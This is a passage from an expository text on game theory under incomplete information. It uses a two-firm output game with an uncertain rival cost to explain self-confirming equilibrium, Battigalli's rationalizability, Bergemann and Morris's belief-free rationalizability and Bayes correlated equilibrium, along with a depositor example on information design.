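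The mistaken firm 1 in the hypergame is not in a self-confirming equilibrium if it sees the price, because it expects a price of 7 and the price is 3 or 4. But it can be in one if it moves first and firm 2 can't produce more than 1 unit. Suppose firm 2's cost is 6 and firm 1 believes it is 0. Firm 1 then produces 4, sees firm 2 produce 1 as expected, and never learns that it would earn more by producing 6.

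This gives a better answer to the complaint that subjective models can explain anything. A modeller who assumes that players have long experience can discard every belief that experience would have refuted, but then has to know what the players observe. If firm 1 were also unsure about demand, it might blame a low price on weak demand and keep its mistaken view of its rival.

### Possible costs without probabilities

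A modeller can also avoid choosing beliefs and ask which actions some belief could justify. Battigalli describes a form of rationalizability for games with uncertain payoffs. It works like the elimination of outputs under complete information, except that it keeps track of firm 2's two types separately:

1. Firm 1 never produces more than 4.5, its best output if firm 2 produces nothing. Firm 2 therefore produces at least 3.75 if its cost is 0 and at least 0.75 if its cost is 6.
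2. Since firm 2 always produces at least 0.75, firm 1 never produces more than 4.125. This raises firm 2's minimum outputs, which lowers firm 1's maximum again, and so on.
3. From the other end, firm 2 never produces more than 6, so firm 1 produces at least 1.5. This lowers firm 2's maximum outputs, which raises firm 1's minimum.

The ranges shrink to those in the last row of the first table. Firm 1's lowest remaining output is 2, which it produces when it plays for the worst case, and its highest is 4, which it produces when it is sure that its rival's cost is high.

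A theorem by Battigalli for finite games explains why the ranges include all these cases. Whatever beliefs a modeller adds to the game, every Bayesian equilibrium uses only rationalizable actions. Conversely, the modeller can choose beliefs, possibly without a common prior, that produce an equilibrium in which every rationalizable action occurs.

In Bergemann and Morris's *belief-free rationalizability*, a modeller specifies what each type considers possible, but not how likely it is. This can make a large difference in coordination games. In the electronic mail game, neither player ever invested because there was a small probability that messages would be lost. Without fixed probabilities, a player who has heard nothing could still think the other is very likely to invest. Investing therefore remains rationalizable for everyone except a player 1 who knows the project is bad.

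Trade also becomes possible again. In Lipman's eight-state model, two traders could exchange the asset only in states L1 and H1, and neither expected to gain when the states were equally likely. If each trader can have a different prior, the seller may think L1 is more likely while the buyer thinks H1 is, and both agree to trade.

Bergemann and Morris concede that their concept is "very permissive", and a range of 2 to 4 for firm 1 may be too wide for someone who has to act on it. They reply that a modeller can add whatever is known about the players, and they credit Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi with a 2003 version that allows arbitrary restrictions on beliefs. Even a rough idea of firm 1's belief is enough for a fairly precise prediction. If it is common knowledge that firm 1's probability for a low cost is between 0.4 and 0.6, firm 1's range shrinks to between 2.8 and 3.2. Firm 2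 then produces 4.4 to 4.6 with a low cost and 1.4 to 1.6 with a high one.

### Unknown information with a shared prior

It is often easier to estimate how common each cost is than to find out what each firm has learned about its rival. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) point out that players' information is hard to observe because it is in their minds. They keep a common prior over payoffs but allow players to have any information about those payoffs. Their 2016 paper, *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, extends this approach to players who are known to have some information and may have more.

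The possible outcomes are the *Bayes correlated equilibria*. To find them, imagine a mediator who knows firm 2's cost, c, and privately recommends an output to each firm. Let π(c) be the prior probability of c, and let σ(q1, q2 | c) be the probability that the mediator recommends q1 and q2 when the cost is c. Firm 1 is willing to follow a recommendation of q1 if, for every other output q1′,

Σ π(c) · σ(q1, q2 | c) · [u1(q1, q2) − u1(q1′, q2)] ≥ 0

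where u1 is firm 1's profit and the sum runs over c and q2. This is the *obedience* condition. Firm 2 knows its cost, so a similar condition must hold for it at each cost separately. The mediator doesn't have to exist. A recommendation stands for whatever information would lead a firm to choose that output.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, give an example with one player, a depositor whose bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Leaving the money in gains the depositor y if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is not, while withdrawing pays 0. If y is 0.9 and the depositor never withdraws from a solvent bank but withdraws from an insolvent one with probability r, leaving the money in is worthwhile only if 0.9 − (1 − r) ≥ 0. So r must be at least 0.1, which means no information could make the depositor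 always stay.

If the depositor already has a signal that is right 70% of the time, the minimum r rises to 0.43. The depositor keeps this signal whatever else they learn, so fewer outcomes are possible when a player is known to have more information.

The obedience conditions restrict the duopoly more than the ranges of 2 to 4 and 1 to 5 suggest. Suppose both firms know that the two costs are equally likely. An obedient firm 1 produces half the difference between 9 and the output it expects from firm 2. Averaged over all recommendations and costs, each firm's output is half the difference between 9 and the other's average output, so both average 3 whatever else they know. Bergemann and Morris prove that, in a class of games with quadratic payoffs and many players, average actions are the same in every equilibrium that satisfies obedience.

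Firm 1's average profit is also nearly fixed. Like firm 2's, it equals 9 plus the variance of the firm's own output. Since firm 1's output stays between 2 and 4 and averages 3, this variance is at most 1. Firm 1 therefore averages between 9 and 10, whether it knows nothing about firm 2's cost, spies on it, or observes it openly. The shared prior makes the prediction this precise. Without it, firm 1 averages 7 if it plays for the worst case and 8 if it is overconfident and firm 2 doesn't notice.
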